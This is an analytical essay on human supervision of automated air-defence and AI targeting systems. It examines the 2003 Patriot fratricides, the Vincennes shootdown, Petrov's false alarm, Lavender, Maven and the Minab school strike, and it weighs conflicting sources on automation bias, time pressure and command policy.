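Surveys and simulations cannot show what people do when they believe a missile is about to hit them. Several air defence crews have wrongly believed this and shot down airliners or their own side's aircraft. Investigators then tried to establish what each crew saw and believed, and how long it had. In arguing against short vetoes, Sharkey cites two of these cases, in which American Patriot batteries destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 during the invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. Sharkey dates the shootdowns to 2004, but they happened in March and April 2003. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, gave Parliament the findings on the Tornado in May 2004, and the US military released its findings on the F/A-18 that December.

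### A Tornado mistaken for a missile

Shortly before 3 a.m. on March 23, 2003, an RAF Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when the radar screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. It seemed to be coming straight at the battery. The system sent a friend-or-foe query and got no reply. The crew fired and hit the Tornado, killing its pilot and navigator instantly. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF's inquiry, estimates that the crew had about one minute to decide.

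Several faults had to coincide. The Patriot computer recognised anti-radiation missiles by criteria broad enough to cover types from all over the world, and the descending Tornado met them. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a loss of power, that triggered no cockpit warning. The battery had not loaded the second, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach its headquarters only through a neighbouring unit and knew little about other air traffic.

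The Army had trained Patriot crews "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". Their training covered general types of threat, but not Iraq's particular weapons or how to recognise false alarms. This crew was therefore less prepared than the Berlin students who had already seen their aid fail.

The RAF's investigators thought that a delay would probably have saved the Tornado, because the computer would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. More time could have helped by letting better data arrive, even if the Patriot crew had thought no harder. That is a different benefit from the one Sharkey has in mind, and the crew could have gained it only by waiting while a missile seemed to be heading for them.

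The United States and Britain emphasised different causes. According to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found no negligence by the crew. The British listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned how the US Army had programmed, trained, connected or authorised its Patriot batteries.

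### The F/A-18 and the order to get ready

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second check before anything else was fired. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), a first-hand account by an Army psychologist, reports that they tried to ensure this by leaving batteries in automatic mode but keeping the launchers on standby, so that nothing could launch until somebody readied them.

On April 2 the system reported a ballistic missile over central Iraq. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the order caused a launch that killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of the F/A-18. Hawley thinks the director either did not know the batteries' mode or forgot it under pressure.

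The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's account that operators at two batteries and the command post each identified a hostile missile, and that their agreement made them all "increasingly confident". Their agreement was weak evidence of a real missile if the same fault or shared data had misled them all.

According to *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a television report that relies partly on unnamed Army sources, the display showed a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on the battery. An operator could have pressed a tab to check whether the object was flying at a missile's speed or an aircraft's slower speed, but the interceptors launched before anyone did.

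This check might not have worked. Central Command concluded that the operators had mistaken the jet for a missile, in which case its speed might have shown that it was not one. Hawley says that radar interference had created a false track, and that the interceptor, with no missile to hit, steered itself into a jet that happened to be nearby. The false track's speed might have looked plausible for a missile. According to Riggs, the battalion's data recorders were not working, so investigators could not replay what the crews had seen.

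Accounts of the blame also differ. Hawley says an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director because it believed there had been enough evidence to stop the interceptor after launch. Hawley considers this an obvious case of hindsight bias, since the crews had done what the Army had taught them. A Central Command spokeswoman told The Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted. Both statements could be true if senior officers rejected the board's recommendation.

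### Approval, veto and the odds of a false alarm

In the British account of the Tornado case, the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to launch, so their decision looks like an approval (Sharkey's Level 3) rather than a short veto. In their comparison of Patriot and Aegis, Kahn and colleagues likewise say that Patriot was in semi-automatic mode in some of the 2003 incidents and that a person confirmed the engagement.

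The F/A-18 case formally involved a veto, but the director did not realise that the order had opened a veto window. A longer window would have helped only if somebody had noticed it was open. The case is therefore better evidence that people lose track of what an automatic system is about to do than that they reason badly during a countdown.

Both cases support Sharkey's broader claim that people tend to accept a target that a computer proposes. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, gives a reason why this was especially risky in Iraq. Patriot engaged nine Iraqi missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the system had recognised all nine missiles and mistaken only one sortie in 1,000 for a missile, it would have raised 41 false alarms, and 82% of its missile warnings would have been wrong. Even with one mistake in 10,000 sorties,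 about 31% of the warnings would have been wrong.

The Army had designed Patriot's procedures for heavy missile attacks, in which nearly every warning would be real. The board judged Patriot's defence against missiles a substantial success, since none of the nine missiles did damage. Crews had good reason to trust the system to hit a missile, but much less to trust it when it classified an object as one. The board also found that the encrypted friend-or-foe system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and that a battery could be "very much alone" because air defence systems did not share data well.

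Hawley traces part of the problem to the origin of Patriot's automatic mode. A contractor's engineer told Hawley that its logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower, among friendly and civilian aircraft, where classification is much harder. Its automatic mode was also nearly all-or-nothing, with few points where an operator could influence an engagement.

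The Army general responsible for air defence asked Hawley's laboratory how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* adds that the general worried about an "unwarranted trust in automation" and that crews seemed not to take in what their displays showed. The second problem resembles that of the students who opened the right readings and still missed the contradiction, although no record shows where the Patriot crews were looking.

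### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system recorded radar tracks, so investigators could compare what the crew remembered with the data on their consoles. The table gives the sequence of events from the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), with times in GMT and distances in nautical miles.

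| Time | Distance | Recorded altitude | What happened on the *Vincennes* |
|---|---|---|---|
| **06:47** | 47 | Just after take-off | An operator labels the track "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| **06:50** | 34 | 6,160 feet | An operator reports an F-14 fighter |
| **06:51** | 29 | 7,000 feet | The ship announces that it will fire at 20 miles; an officer suggests an airliner |
| **06:52** | 20 | About 10,000 feet | The captain holds fire |
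| **06:53** | 16 | 11,230 feet | Reports of falling altitude begin late in this minute |
| **06:54** | 12 | 12,370 feet | The captain orders the launch |
| **Impact** | 8 | 13,500 feet | Two missiles hit the airliner |

The airliner climbed steadily along its assigned air corridor the whole time, but two mistakes led the ship's crew to believe it was a fighter diving at them.

The F-14 label came from a transponder query. The operator's device picked up replies from a set distance, which did not move with the aircraft. The operator selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, an airport that fighters also used, and left the device set to that distance for almost 90 seconds. Unusual atmospheric conditions probably carried a reply to the ship from a military aircraft on the ground, and the crew associated its code with Iranian F-14s. Aegis never recorded this code for the airliner.

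The reports that the aircraft was diving came from a sailor who relayed information about the track and whose own display would have shown it climbing. Three others said they had also believed it was diving, though they may not have reached that belief independently. The captain's air defence adviser passed the reports on without looking at the display in front of him, and later said, "I had no reason to doubt them."

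Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone convinced of a story unconsciously distorts the data to fit it. This closely resembles the confirmation bias on Sharkey's list. But the investigators also allowed for a simpler mistake, in which the sailor read out the aircraft's distance, which really was falling, and listeners took the numbers for its altitude.

The captain first heard of a possible threat about three minutes and 40 seconds before deciding to fire, and had less than a minute for the final decision. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the same time. One of its guns had jammed, and a full turn at 30 knots had tilted the ship sharply and sent equipment falling in the control room. The inquiry also mentions, as an influence on the decision, the Iraqi missile strike on the frigate USS *Stark* the year before, which gave the crew good reason to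 fear missing an attack.

The captain waited until the aircraft was about ten miles away instead of firing at 20 miles, which gained about a minute and a half. Nobody used that time to check the altitude, although one officer had a reason for doubt and several consoles showed the correct figure. The captain was busy with the gunboats, and the people watching the aircraft were already convinced it was a threat.

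The captain of USS *Sides*, eighteen miles from the *Vincennes*, judged the same aircraft harmless. It would not pass close to his ship, it was emitting no detectable radar, and he knew that F-14s had limited ability to attack ships. Two of his crew thought it was a civilian flight. The crew of the *Sides* was not in a gun battle and the aircraft was not flying towards them, so the captain's judgement is only limited evidence that the mistake on the *Vincennes* was avoidable.

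The investigating admiral recommended no discipline, but the head of Central Command censured the air defence adviser for not checking the reports. The secretary of defense then had the censure withdrawn. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Admiral William Crowe, put the main blame on Iran for letting an airliner fly into a gunfight.

### Whether Aegis identified an airliner

People supplied both the first label in the Aegis system, "unknown, assumed enemy", and the F-14 tag that later appeared on the large display. The US Department of Defense inquiry does not support the common claim, which Kahn and colleagues repeat, that Aegis identified an airliner. Crowe wrote that Aegis was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". Its radar operators could not even judge an aircraft's size.

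Aegis had the correct altitude, speed, course and transponder reply. Airliners use that kind of reply, but military aircraft can send it too. The investigating admiral concluded that a captain who relied only on the system's data "might not have engaged". Crowe was more doubtful, because the aircraft would still have been unidentified, closing and silent.

The F-14 label began with an operator who trusted an instrument reading and attached it to the wrong aircraft. After that, people deferred to one another, so automation bias does not quite describe what happened. It was not algorithm aversion either, because the crew did not reject a correct recommendation. A confident report from a colleague had much the same effect as a computer's label, so replacing the computer's recommendation with a human one would not necessarily have made the captain's decision safer.

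The ship's displays made altitude harder to check than it needed to be. The large screens showed an aircraft's position, course and speed, but not its current altitude. To see that the airliner was climbing, someone had to read its altitude on a small console, remember it and compare it with the next reading. This required working memory, which the noise and the gun battle were already straining.

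### How the Army and Navy used similar systems

Kahn and colleagues use Patriot and Aegis to argue that an organisation can build automation bias into its procedures. The Army made automatic mode the default on Patriot and trained crews through rote drills. The Navy involved several qualified sailors in identifying each track, even when Aegis could do it automatically, and taught them that the equipment might fail. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Army relied more on the machine and the Navy more on people, and that neither approach prevented disaster.

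The conclusion is sound, but the comparison is rough. The Navy manual they quote dates from 1991, three years after the *Vincennes* shootdown, so it may reflect lessons from that case. Under the manual, if time was short and the correct reply did not come, crews were to "assume that the contact is an enemy." Distrust of the equipment thus became a presumption against the aircraft, the opposite of the legal presumption Sharkey wants people to apply.

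Some of the contrast also comes from differences between the two systems. An Aegis crew can switch on separate automatic rules for sending friend-or-foe queries, labelling tracks and firing. Patriot's automatic mode, as Hawley describes it, offered far fewer such choices. Nobody can say which service's approach was safer, because there were so few accidents and they happened in different wars and against different threats.

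### Later shootdowns

On January 8, 2020, hours after Iran had fired missiles at US forces in Iraq, an Iranian air defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 near Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iranian accident investigators reported that the unit had moved its launcher and failed to realign it with north, so the airliner, which was climbing away from Tehran, appeared to be coming from a different direction. The operator tried to reach the command centre, got no answer, and fired without the required permission.

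As in the Tornado case, the equipment gave wrong information and the crew was cut off from anyone who could have corrected it. The crew had less than a minute, but thinking carefully about the display would not have revealed that its compass direction was wrong. Only a source outside the unit, or a check when the crew set up the launcher, could have exposed the error. The Iranian account places much of the blame on the operator. A Canadian forensic team found no evidence of a planned attack but held Iran's civil and military authorities responsible, partly because they had left the airspace open. Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone fits this dispute well.

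In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg*, which also uses Aegis, shot down an F/A-18 from its own carrier group over the Red Sea and nearly hit another. The two aviators in the downed jet ejected and survived. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that many problems contributed, some systemic, and points to the strain that months of Houthi attacks had put on control-room crews. Despite 36 years of improvements to Aegis, a tired crew expecting missiles could still mistake a friendly aircraft for one.

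### Crews who doubted the warning

The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov is the best-known example of a person who refused to believe a machine. He was on duty at a bunker near Moscow on the night of September 26, 1983, when a new satellite system reported that the United States had launched one nuclear missile, then four more. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. The satellites had misidentified sunlight reflected from clouds as missile exhaust.

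In later interviews Petrov gave several reasons. A real first strike would have involved hundreds of missiles, not five. He was an engineer who knew the system well and thought the military had rushed it into service. Ground radars, which were independent of the satellites, showed nothing. Even so, he put the chance of a real attack at about one half.

Petrov was also better placed to doubt than a Patriot crew. He had minutes instead of seconds to decide, and his job was to report an attack, not to fire. If the alarm had been real, the radars would have picked up the missiles some minutes later. Waiting for them would have left the Soviet leadership less time to respond, but a Patriot crew that waited risked letting a missile hit its own battery. Petrov's general knowledge of how a nuclear war would start also helped him doubt the alarm. Such knowledge gave the Patriot crew that shot down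 the Tornado no similar reason to doubt, because an Iraqi attack on a radar might have looked like a single anti-radiation missile.

Petrov received little credit at the time for doubting the machine. By his account, his superiors reprimanded him for failing to keep the log properly during the alarm. The penalty was mild, but it could teach other officers that departing from the machine's answer invites scrutiny even when the decision is correct.

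Some Patriot crews resisted false warnings under conditions much closer to those of the fatal cases. According to Riggs, the system also labelled the second F/A-18 near Karbala as a missile. A battery about 100 miles to the south had orders to fire, but its officers waited to examine the flight data and did not fire. They were farther from the supposed threat and had more time.

The next day, the battery that had shot down White's jet showed 15 ballistic missiles on its screens at once. The crew had lost contact with its headquarters and was authorised to fire. Its officers did not trust the system and did not fire. Riggs's sources believed the tracks were friendly aircraft.

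This resembles the caution of the Berlin students who had seen their aid fail. But the battery's soldiers had been seeing false missile tracks for weeks before they shot down White. They believed the track that led them to fire because it did not resemble the false ones they knew. Experience of failure seems to have helped them mainly with the kinds of failure they could recognise. A report of 15 missiles at once was also suspicious in itself, much like the report of five missiles that Petrov received.

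### A small human role as the normal one

Bode and Watts say that meaningful control requires an operator to understand how the system works and where it fails, understand the situation, and be able to question the machine's choice. Petrov met all three conditions, but the crew that shot down the Tornado arguably met none, since the Army had taught them to trust the system and they could see little of the surrounding air traffic.

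Bode and Watts argue that such accidents result from the operator's job itself. As machines took over more tasks, operators went from actively controlling the systems to passively supervising them, and their remaining role became "minimal but impossibly complex". An operator may have nothing to do for months, then have to understand a complicated system and a confused situation and overrule the machine, all within seconds. Bode and Watts think this sets operators up to fail. Armed forces mostly responded to the accidents by changing tactics, without asking whether operators should have this role at all, and Bode and Watts think this is how a minimal human role came to seem normal.

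The American response in 2003 partly contradicts this. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. It clearly did not regard the crews' existing role as acceptable. But Hawley says that ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask for permission, so the rule in effect took Patriot out of action, and it caused no harm only because no more Iraqi missiles came.

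Hawley's account of the following years fits Bode and Watts's analysis better. The Army accepted that Patriot could be wrong and began teaching crews to question its classifications, but it did not make their training much longer. Crews still made similar mistakes when tests of new software departed from the script. Official rules required "positive human control", which in Hawley's experience could mean little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

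We cannot conclude from the accidents alone that a larger human role would have been safer. On the *Vincennes*, people did most of the identification and got it wrong. Bode and Watts's three conditions explain this error better than the size of the human role does. The crew had a large role, but those who could have questioned the F-14 report were either too busy or saw no need.

### The limits of accident evidence

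Investigators know the outcome, which makes a missed clue seem more obvious than it was. On the *Vincennes*, the aircraft's altitude was one number among dozens at the time. It stands out now only because we know that the aircraft was climbing and that this mattered.

One piece of evidence is less open to this problem. In 1992 Hawley drew on earlier research into automation to write a paper warning the Army about relying on Patriot's automatic mode. After the 2003 shootdowns, a technical specialist on the Army's investigation said that the paper had "predicted everything that happened". Hawley is reporting praise for his own work, and a general warning is more likely to prove right than a specific forecast. But the paper at least shows that the explanation was available before the shootdowns.

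Inquiries also depend heavily on recordings. Several people on the *Vincennes* clearly remembered the aircraft at about 7,800 feet, well below its true altitude when they fired. The tapes showed that it passed through that height 33 seconds after the missiles hit, as it fell. Without the tapes, investigators would have had several witnesses who wrongly agreed that the aircraft had been diving. Crowe's first public statement had also described a dive. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe also wrongly said that the aircraft was outside its air corridor. For the F/A-18, investigators had no such recording to correct the crews' memories.

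The organisation that trained the crew or bought the weapon often runs the inquiry, and it may prefer some explanations to others. It may also keep much of the evidence secret. The Defense Science Board published only a short summary of its report on Patriot, and the Navy removed many passages from the *Vincennes* report.

Shootdowns are also a biased sample of supervisors' decisions, because they leave out cases in which a crew fails to fire at a real threat. In 1987, for example, the crew of the *Stark* did not stop two Iraqi missiles, and 37 sailors died. Someone who studied only the *Vincennes* might conclude that crews should wait longer before firing, which is the opposite of what the *Stark* alone might suggest.

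Errors that supervisors catch rarely lead to a public inquiry, and this is the biggest gap in the evidence. Riggs saw one before the war, when a contractor burst into a Patriot operations centre shouting at the crew not to shoot. Soldiers there said they had nearly brought down a Navy F/A-18. The report also refers to hundreds of false missile tracks. Without a count of the errors that crews caught, the two shootdowns are consistent with human supervision that was nearly useless or very good. If Patriot crews had faced four false tracks that called for a decision, two shootdowns would mean that they had caught half of the system's mistakes. If they had faced 200, they would have caught 99%. These figures are illustrations rather than estimates, because many of the false tracks may have vanished by themselves or threatened nothing.

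## Reports on AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran

Investigators of the air defence shootdowns could interview the crews and sometimes replay their radar data. Much less is public about targeting software. Most of what outsiders know about its use in Gaza and Iran comes from journalists, whose sources usually spoke anonymously and often knew only one part of the process.

Officers who review lists of targets, unlike missile crews, can often postpone a strike at little risk to their own side. If they still approve a wrong target, they may have trusted the software too much to check it (complacency), had too little time (haste), or relied on wrong data. Commanders may also have decided in advance how many mistakes and bystanders' deaths to accept. Longer reviews would help most against haste and hardly at all against wrong data or a deliberate policy.

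### Lavender and the 20-second review

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham described the Israeli program Lavender in +972 Magazine, drawing on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said the program scored nearly everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Early in the war it marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, mostly to make sure the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women.

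Keating (2026) sums up this account in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, saying Israeli personnel often served as a "rubber stamp" for a system that was wrong up to 10% of the time. According to the officers, the 10% figure came from a manual check of several hundred names. The people wrongly marked included police officers, rescue workers, relatives of militants, and people who shared a militant's name or used a phone that had once belonged to one.

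The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. The dispute is partly about wording, since a database that ranks people could fit both descriptions. But the two accounts conflict over whether analysts made independent checks. Records of the reviews could settle that question, but they are not public.

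Both sides therefore agree only that a system of this kind existed. The figures of 20 seconds and 10% come from anonymous officers, who may have wanted to shift responsibility to a machine or to their superiors, although they also described their own conduct unfavourably. Any claim about how many deaths in Gaza resulted from hurried approvals is an inference.

If the officers are right, the main problem was what reviewers checked, more than how quickly they did it. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 names are wrong and 20 of the wrong names belong to women. A perfect check of each target's sex removes those 20 and leaves 80 mistakes, whether it takes 20 seconds or 20 minutes. To find the other 80, reviewers would have needed evidence about what each man did, and the officers said the army did not require them to look at the raw intelligence.

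Later reporting put more emphasis on how much risk to civilians commanders accepted. In December 2024 The New York Times reported, from military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, that an order on the first day of the war let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike. In earlier conflicts with Hamas, officers had often approved strikes only if they expected no civilian deaths, and had rarely accepted ten or more. The army acknowledged that its rules had changed but said it had followed the law. The officers +972 interviewed had also described a limit of 15 or 20 civilians for a strike on a junior militant. They said the number of people Lavender marked depended on the score the army required.

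These thresholds might matter more than the reviews, as a hypothetical example shows. An army makes 100 strikes on people a program has marked as targets, ten of them wrongly, and each strike also kills five bystanders on average.

| Policy | Wrongly marked people killed | Bystanders killed | Total civilians killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Approve every name** | 10 | 500 | 510 |
| **Catch every wrong name** | 0 | 450 | 450 |
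| **Approve every name, but halve the bystanders killed per strike** | 10 | 250 | 260 |

In this example, perfect review prevents 60 deaths, while the stricter limit on bystanders prevents 250 without correcting any misidentifications. Review would matter more if most of the marked people were alone when the army attacked.

Command policy best explains the published accounts of Lavender. Complacency fits less well because the officers said the task required very little checking. They also said the army had measured the error rate before it approved wide use of the program, which would mean its commanders knowingly accepted the mistakes. If the army's denial is accurate and analysts did examine each target independently, bad intelligence or poor judgement would be more likely explanations.

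### One thousand targets in a day

The United States relied on its Maven Smart System when it and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. According to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026), Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, and intercepted communications into one picture. Commanders can ask for a list of targets of a certain type, such as missile batteries, ranked by importance. Maven also proposes which unit should attack and with what weapon. After a strike, it can use damage reports to produce a new list within minutes. The US version used Anthropic's language model Claude, which the Pentagon has since barred in a dispute over limits on its use.

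Keating cites a Bloomberg report that US forces struck 1,000 targets on the first day. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says instead that the system suggested roughly 1,000 targets that day. The number of suggestions that people rejected would be much better evidence of how they supervised the system than either figure.

One person reviewing 1,000 targets in 24 hours without a break would have 86 seconds for each. Twenty people sharing the list would have 29 minutes per target. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that reviewers would normally have confirmed targets during the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, so the table also gives the times for two days.

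| Reviewers | Time per target, 24 hours | Time per target, 48 hours |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 86 seconds | 2.9 minutes |
| **20** | 29 minutes | 58 minutes |
| **200** | 4.8 hours | 9.6 hours |

Reviewers who worked twelve-hour shifts would have half as long. The number of reviewers is not public. Albergotti writes that thousands of people gather intelligence and build target lists, but that is a different job from the final review. Without the number of reviewers, neither this arithmetic nor the totals for the war can establish whether they had too little time. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day, so the opening day was about three times as busy as the average.

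The calculation also assumes that reviewers saw each target for the first time that day. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) reports that the two militaries had spent "thousands of hours" preparing their lists, and that the United States had planned for a war with Iran for decades. A reviewer might need only a minute to check a missile battery photographed the day before, but would need much longer for a building that nobody had examined for years.

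According to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%. Under the assumptions of the earlier example of a disputed vehicle, Maven would be right in only 22% of its disagreements with an analyst, so an analyst who deferred to it would usually be making a mistake. But the data are two years older than the war and concern recognising objects in images, so they are of little use for judging Maven's reliability on a fixed building whose description comes from a database.

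The head of US Central Command, which ran the campaign, said on March 11 that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Central Command could keep that promise and still leave reviewers with no real chance to find a mistake. Nilza Amaral of the British think tank Chatham House, whom Klare quotes, fears that approval could become "a mere formality". In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval might not be enough to ensure control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). These warnings about what could happen are reasonable, but they don't establish how reviewers behaved in February.

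### The strike on the school in Minab

One of the first day's targets was the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in south-eastern Iran. The building had once been part of a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's ideological military force. Satellite images that The Washington Post examined show that a wall had separated the building from the base since 2015, that it had its own entrances by early 2016, and that an outdoor play area was visible in 2017. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis that dates the wall to between 2013 and 2016.

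In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool. According to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarises, the tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets. That database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late, and government auditors criticised the programme in 2020. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry.

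In *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, the Associated Press similarly reports that, according to a US official, the people developing targets did not know the building was a school. Sources disagree about what those people thought it was. One told The Washington Post that the list described it as a factory, while another mentioned an arms depot in the same area. Cohen's July report for CNN, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, says officials believed the site was a naval base.

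The military had at least two chances to catch the mistake before the attack. US doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, which checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. Three people told The Washington Post that older targets may not have been vetted again because of the speed and scale of the campaign. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a war would be unthinkable, but it remains unclear whether anybody ordered vetting for this target.

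The other chance was the warnings in the databases that intelligence about possible targets in Iran was severely out of date. Cohen's sources say that senior commanders bypassed these warnings for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets, and that this contributed directly to the strike. If so, the reviewers had a reason for doubt and might also have had time to act on it. If 100 of the 1,000 targets carried such a warning, 20 people reviewing only those would have had almost five hours for each, or about two and a half if they worked twelve-hour shifts.

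On the morning of the attack, teachers heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and phoned parents to ask them to collect their children. The provincial governor said the missile hit at about 10:45, but one father told The Washington Post that he arrived at about 11:20 and was waiting at the entrance when the attack began, so the time is uncertain. Eight munitions experts who reviewed a video for the newspaper identified a US Tomahawk missile hitting a building near the school. In March the United States opened a formal investigation after a preliminary assessment pointed to an American missile, according to WYSU's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026).

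Estimates of the number of deaths differ.

| Origin of the figure | Reported by | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| **Hospital doctors, first day** | Associated Press, through a resident | At least 108 bodies |
| **Iranian state media, March** | The Washington Post | At least 175 |
| **No origin given, March** | WYSU | At least 165 |
| **UN and Iranian officials** | Livingstone | At least 168, more than 100 of them under 12 |
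| **Iranian state media, later figure** | Associated Press | 168 |
| **Iranian state media, July report** | Cohen | 168 children and 14 adults |
| **Airwars, a British group that records civilian casualties** | Associated Press | 157 to 168 |

Airwars's range is the most reliable because it is based on 157 names, 123 of children and 34 of adults. The range also suggests that 168, which Cohen's account gives as the number of children, was the total for children and adults.

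### Whether AI was to blame

Current and former officials have mostly blamed people. Klare quotes a New York Times report in which officials called the strike "human error in wartime" and thought new technology was unlikely to have caused it. Albergotti's sources argue that AI would probably have avoided the mistake. Public information showed a school on the site, and software that compares satellite images pixel by pixel could have found the new wall and entrance. Reviewers who noticed something odd could have asked for such a comparison, but it is unclear whether anyone did.

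Critics have blamed overreliance on AI. According to Klare's account of Central Command's preliminary assessment, the school ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. The Washington Post's sources say Maven suggested, located and ranked targets while the US was planning the campaign. Albergotti's sources reply that the base was a "deliberate" target, which people would have chosen long in advance from intelligence and satellite images. They say the military uses AI mostly for unknown or moving targets.

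These accounts are partly compatible. People may have put the building into the database years ago, and Maven may then have used that entry when it assembled and ranked the list for February 28. A reviewer might have seen an entry with coordinates and a priority, but no sign that the description was old. No public source describes what reviewers saw, so this remains a guess.

| Claim about Minab | Basis |
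|---|---|
| The building had been a school for years | Satellite images and public records |
| A US missile hit it | Video, and officials' accounts of the preliminary assessment |
| An analyst's 2019 finding did not reach the people choosing targets | Anonymous officials, in two separate reports |
| Commanders bypassed warnings about old data | Anonymous sources who spoke to CNN |
| The volume of work overwhelmed the analysts | One anonymous source, as a possibility |
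| Reviewers relied too much on Maven | Mostly inference by critics |

The best-supported cause is bad data. Someone reading only the database entry could have reflected for an hour and still approved the strike, as people did in the simulated drone missions when they had nothing to check the robot's advice against. Bad data do not explain why nobody looked further. The most important evidence on that question is the reported decision to bypass the warnings, which suggests that command policy was responsible and haste was the motive. The haste was partly a choice, because the United States and Israel decided when the war would start, and a building, unlike a missile launcher, would still have been there a day later.

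Albergotti's sources are probably right that the target did not originate with Maven, but they are less convincing when they conclude from this that the technology was not to blame. Software that lets a force strike 1,000 targets in a day also gives its staff 1,000 descriptions to verify, and Albergotti accepts that automation could produce deadly errors at scale. An army that could plan only 100 strikes a day would have had ten times as long to check each one. Complacency may also have contributed, but nobody has reported evidence of it as direct as the clicks and readings that the Berlin researchers recorded.

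Staff cuts are another proposed cause. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sharply reduced an office that Congress had created in 2022 to protect civilians. Wes Bryant, who worked there, told the Associated Press that this had stopped the office from updating the "no-strike lists" of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. A complete list might have saved the school even if its database entry was wrong. But Bryant also said that the lists were already known to be out of date, and the analyst's note had gone astray in 2019, well before the cuts. The shortage of specialists also predates the cuts. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led Project Maven in its first years, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades and that in 2017 it was already hard to find people for the work.

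The official inquiry could settle some of this. A general from outside Central Command submitted a report in April, according to members of Congress. In early July the command was still holding it, and Hegseth said the Pentagon would release it "when the appropriate time is right". President Trump at first suggested that Iran might have fired the missile. In July he accepted that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible, but doubted that any report could be conclusive. By October Palantir, which makes Maven, had changed how the system checks old intelligence, but Keating still described Maven's role as a matter of "ongoing questions".

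Cohen's sources also say that nobody had ordered the usual last stage of the damage assessment, a review of all the relevant intelligence. A US official replied that the inquiry was meant to replace this review, and attributed the delay to failures that went back years. Another source thought the Pentagon feared an embarrassing result. A year earlier, the same kind of review had contradicted Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme, and the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency later lost his job.

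Whatever the reason, Central Command gave only a handful of officers access to the interviews with those involved while strikes on Iran continued. The people still reviewing targets needed the kind of feedback that Kahneman and Klein describe, but most could not learn how their colleagues had missed the war's clearest example of a wrong entry.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the same war, the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN revealed the episode on September 18 (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). One source called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said it had "almost started a war".

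Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) gives the fullest account of how the error happened. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered information about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined open sources with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report and circulated it. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and it is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system.

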